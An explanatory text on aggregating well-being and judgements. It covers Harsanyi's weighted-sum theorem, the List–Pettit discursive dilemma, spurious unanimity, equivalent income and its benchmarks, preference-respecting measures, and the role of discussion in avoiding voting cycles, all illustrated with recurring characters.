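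A utilitarian ranking of two options doesn't depend on where the well-being scale's zero is set, because moving the zero changes both totals by the same amount. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, finds that even when researchers can compare both levels and gains in well-being between people, any workable rule has to ignore a range of distributional issues. Such comparisons avoid the impossibility in Arrow's theorem, but a rule that values equality in a particular way may need more information than they provide.

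### Harsanyi's weighted sum

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for combining people's judgements by adding them up, starting from their preferences about risk. If a person's preferences between gambles are consistent in certain ways, economists can represent them with numbers called utilities. Suppose Ines can choose between a steady job as a veterinary nurse and a gamble that leaves her either opening her hospital or unemployed. She would take the gamble only if the chance of opening the hospital was above 80%. If the hospital has a utility of 1 and unemployment 0, the job has a utility of 0.8.

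Harsanyi assumed that society's preferences between gambles are consistent in the same ways, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. He proved that society must then rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities:

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + a₃U₃ + …

Each U is one person's utility and each a is a weight. If society also prefers any option that at least one person prefers and nobody opposes, the weights can all be positive.

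A coin toss shows why the combined judgement must be a weighted sum. Suppose the toss decides which of two people gets a utility of 1 and which gets 0. Each has an expected utility of 0.5, so each is indifferent between the toss and a certain outcome that gives them both 0.5. Society must then be indifferent too, even though the toss always leaves one person with 0. It therefore can't value equality of utility for its own sake, and only a weighted sum treats every such gamble this way.

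Many people have taken this as a proof of utilitarianism. Sen and later John Weymark objected that Harsanyi's utilities describe how people choose between gambles and may not measure well-being. If unemployment counts as zero, the nurse's job could be 80% as good for Ines as the hospital, or it could be 60% as good and she might dislike risk. Adler and Decancq connect utilities to well-being with a further principle, which they name after the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. It requires whoever is judging people's lives to treat an equal chance of gaining or losing the same amount of well-being as neither good nor bad. The job is then 80% as good as the hospital. They find the principle plausible, but a person who thinks it reasonable to be cautious with her own well-being can reject it.

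The theorem doesn't supply the weights either. One seemingly fair method gives everyone's best outcome a utility of 1 and their worst a utility of 0, which assumes that everyone has the same amount to gain. Adler suggests setting everyone's scale by two sets of circumstances, one very good and one very bad, in each of which people are equally well off whatever their preferences. Somebody still has to judge which circumstances qualify, and that requires the kind of comparison between people that Robbins questioned.

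Peter Diamond questioned Harsanyi's assumption about society. Suppose two patients need the only available kidney, and it would be equally good for either to have it. On Harsanyi's assumptions, tossing a coin is no better than giving it to one of them outright. Many people think the toss is fairer because it gives both a chance. A defender of Harsanyi can answer that unfair treatment is itself bad for a person and so belongs in her utility, but then researchers have to measure that harm too.

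### Voting on what makes a life good

A group could set aside what its members want and ask what they believe. Suppose Jonas, Marta and Ines are judging the life of a retired fisherman. They agree that his life is good if and only if he has both health and companionship.

| | Does he have health? | Does he have companionship? | Is his life good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Marta | Yes | No | No |
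| Ines | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

The majority view is inconsistent even though each student's view is consistent. Legal scholars first noticed this in courts, where one majority of judges can find that there was a valid contract, another that the defendant broke it, and a third that the defendant is not liable.

The problem is not peculiar to majority voting, as List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, prove. They consider groups that have to decide on at least two separate claims, such as "he has health" and "he has companionship", and on whether both are true. They ask for a method that:

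- works for any consistent set of views that members might hold
- treats all members alike
- treats all claims alike, so that two claims with the same supporters get the same verdict

No such method always gives the group a complete and consistent set of views. Their companion paper, also called *Aggregating sets of judgments*, compares this result with Arrow's and finds that the two are related but that neither follows trivially from the other.

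The requirement to treat all claims alike is the easiest to give up, since whether the fisherman's life is good depends on the answers to the other two questions. The group could vote only on health and companionship and infer from the results that his life is good, or it could vote only on whether his life is good and conclude that it isn't. An official index whose designers agree on the components and then calculate a total resembles the first method, while asking people for an overall judgement resembles the second. The two methods can conflict even if everyone is well informed and reasons correctly.

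A group that votes separately on each condition for a decision can reach a result that none of its members wants. List and Pettit describe three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety device. Each thinks the sacrifice is worth making only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss of pay. Each employee rejects a different condition and accepts the other two, so every condition has majority support. If they vote on the conditions, they end up making a sacrifice that all three oppose. Voting directly on the sacrifice avoids this, but the group then can't explain its decision, because a majority accepts every condition for making the sacrifice.

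### Agreeing for opposite reasons

The three employees agree to refuse the sacrifice, but for different reasons. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin argued that agreement may carry little weight when the reasons behind it are incompatible, and called such cases "spurious unanimity".

Suppose two islanders, Anna and Piet, support a public grant for Ines's animal hospital. Anna wants new families to move to the island and thinks there is an 80% chance that the hospital will attract them. Piet wants the island to stay as it is and thinks there is an 80% chance that farmers will use the hospital to expand, leaving no land for newcomers. Each would gain 10 units of well-being by getting their way and lose 10 by not getting it, and the tax for the grant would lower each person's well-being by 1 unit.

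Each expects to gain (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 10) − 1 = 5 units. But if families come, Anna gains 9 and Piet loses 11, and if they don't, the reverse happens. Either way, they lose 2 units between them. The grant has unanimous support only because at least one of them is badly wrong about what it will do.

This is a problem for the seemingly harmless unanimity conditions in Arrow's and Harsanyi's theorems. Harsanyi's theorem avoids it by assuming that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Real voters and survey respondents don't, so a government should not always treat unanimous support as proof that a policy will do good.

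Agreement for different reasons is much less worrying when one outcome can satisfy all of those reasons. A hedonist, a desire theorist and an objective-list theorist may all support a programme against loneliness. If it helps people make friends, all three get what they hoped for, though they may still disagree about how to measure the programme's success.

### Equivalent income and the choice of a benchmark

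One way to combine people's situations without comparing their feelings is to convert each into an equivalent income. This requires a benchmark, which for the vet with a bad back was perfect health. The economist Marc Fleurbaey, who has done much to develop the idea, rejects Arrow's independence condition in favour of a weaker one, which lets a government comparing two options also consider which other options each person finds equally good. Equivalent income depends on that information.

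Somebody has to choose the benchmark, and who counts as worse off can depend on that choice. Suppose Ines earns €30,000 and Marta earns €36,000, and each has two hours of company a week. Ines would give up €1,000 to have ten hours, and Marta would give up €12,000.

| Benchmark | Ines's equivalent income | Marta's equivalent income | Who is worse off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten hours of company | €29,000 | €24,000 | Marta |
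| Two hours of company | €30,000 | €36,000 | Ines |

Fleurbaey and Erik Schokkaert defend perfect health as the benchmark for health. They argue that if nobody were ill, a government could compare people by income alone, without asking how much they care about health. Company has no obvious benchmark, because people want different amounts of it. Fleurbaey and others have suggested using whatever amount is best for each person. If Ines wanted two hours and Marta wanted ten, their equivalent incomes would be €30,000 and €24,000. Using each person's best amount seems the better choice, although it would make someone who had stopped hoping for company look well off.

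The choice of method can greatly affect who is counted as worst off. In a 2015 study by Koen Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert, the people least satisfied with their lives spent more, were healthier and had nicer houses than those with the lowest equivalent incomes. A government that helped only one of these groups would largely miss the other.

Economists also disagree about redistribution. In 1988 Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson showed that closely related money measures can lead a government to reject some transfers from richer to poorer people, even if it gives extra weight to the worse off. A government using these measures will approve every such transfer only if it gives absolute priority to the worst off. Blackorby and Donaldson concluded that the measures were flawed, whereas Fleurbaey and François Maniquet concluded that governments should give absolute priority. Kristof Bosmans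 and colleagues doubt that a government should approve every such transfer, because some would take things that a rich person values greatly and give them to a poor person who hardly wants them.

### What respect for preferences costs

Equivalent income belongs to a family of measures that Adler and Decancq describe. Each measure gives a well-being number to every combination of circumstances and preferences. When two combinations include the same preferences, the one those preferences favour gets the higher number. Adler and Decancq defend this rule as respect for people's autonomy, though they would first correct preferences based on false information or inconsistent reasoning.

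Respecting people's preferences can conflict with the seemingly obvious principle that a person with more of every good thing is better off. Suppose Ines has 3 units of health and 8 of company, while Marta has 2 of health and 7 of company. Ines has more of both, but a measure that respects each woman's preferences could still rank Marta as better off.

1. Ines has more of both, so she is better off than Marta.
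2. Ines cares little about company and would find 4 of health and 2 of company just as good as what she has. Marta cares about it a great deal and would find 9 of health and 3 of company just as good as what she has.
3. If both made these exchanges, neither would be better or worse off than before, by her own preferences.
4. But Marta would now have more of both than Ines, so Marta would be better off.

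Steps 1 and 4 contradict each other. Fleurbaey and Alain Trannoy proved more generally that no measure can both respect everyone's preferences and always count the person with more of everything as better off. Equivalent income avoids the contradiction by applying the second principle only to people who are at the benchmark.

Measures in this family can also disagree. Equivalent income doesn't depend on people's attitudes to risk, but the measures Adler developed from Harsanyi's work do. In a comparison using data on about 20,000 Germans, the people ranked worst off were fairly similar under the two kinds of measure. Results from these measures were closer to each other than to those from income, an objective index or life satisfaction. But a study of whether life in Russia improved between 1995 and 2005 found some substantial differences between them.

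### A shared list of goods

A government could judge everyone's well-being by the same list of goods, regardless of what each person wants. The usual objection is that this overrides people's own views of what is good. Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, replies that measures based on preferences can't fully respect those views either, because people care which preferences they will have.

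Voorhoeve imagines Paul, a struggling artist who could train as a banker and would come to love banking. On a scale from 0 to 1, Paul rates his present life at 0.8 and the life of a successful banker with a banker's tastes at 0.3. After the change, he would rate the banker's life at 1. A measure based on his preferences at each time would show a gain from 0.8 to 1, although he now dreads becoming that person. A measure based only on his present preferences would still rate his life at 0.3 when he is a contented banker. Averaging the two measures would only reduce each fault, not remove it.

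Voorhoeve therefore proposes a list of things that people with very different values can recognise as important. It includes health, leisure, wealth, the life people want with family and friends, and success in their main endeavours. It also includes whatever helps them keep or develop the tastes and aims they want to have. The animal hospital could count as one of Ines's main endeavours, so using such a list doesn't have to mean ignoring her plans.

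The argument shows that no measure reflects people's views completely, but some may still reflect them better than others. Many people's values change slowly, so a measure that used their own weights would probably reflect their views better than one that gave everybody the same weights. The better argument for a shared list is that it is public and much simpler to use. People who disagree about what makes a life good can still check whether someone has received the things on the list.

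### Talking before voting

Discussion could also remove some conflicts before anyone counts votes. In 1948 Duncan Black showed that majority voting never produces a cycle if the number of voters is odd, the options lie along a line and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. The middle voter's favourite then wins. People deciding how warm to keep a room usually have preferences like this.

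Jonas, Marta and Ines do not, but a small change would be enough. Suppose all three come to see the options as a range from achievement through health to companionship, and Marta still puts companionship first but now ranks health above achievement. Health then beats each alternative by two votes to one, and companionship beats achievement, so the circle is gone even though nobody has changed their first choice.

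Christian List and colleagues have found evidence that discussion sometimes brings people's preferences closer to this pattern. Discussion could solve the problem about judgements in a similar way if it changed people's views so that they could be placed in a single line where, for every claim, those who accept it are all on one side and those who reject it are all on the other. But discussion isn't guaranteed to have this effect, so a method that relies on it will sometimes fail. Cass Sunstein has also warned that discussion can push groups towards extremes.

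Discussion can also change what people want, for better or worse. The women in Andhra Pradesh began to demand clean water after talking about their situation, but confident speakers could also persuade others to settle for less. Nor does discussion always produce agreement. If Anna and Piet compared their reasons for supporting the hospital, they would find that they expected opposite things from it, and at least one might withdraw support.
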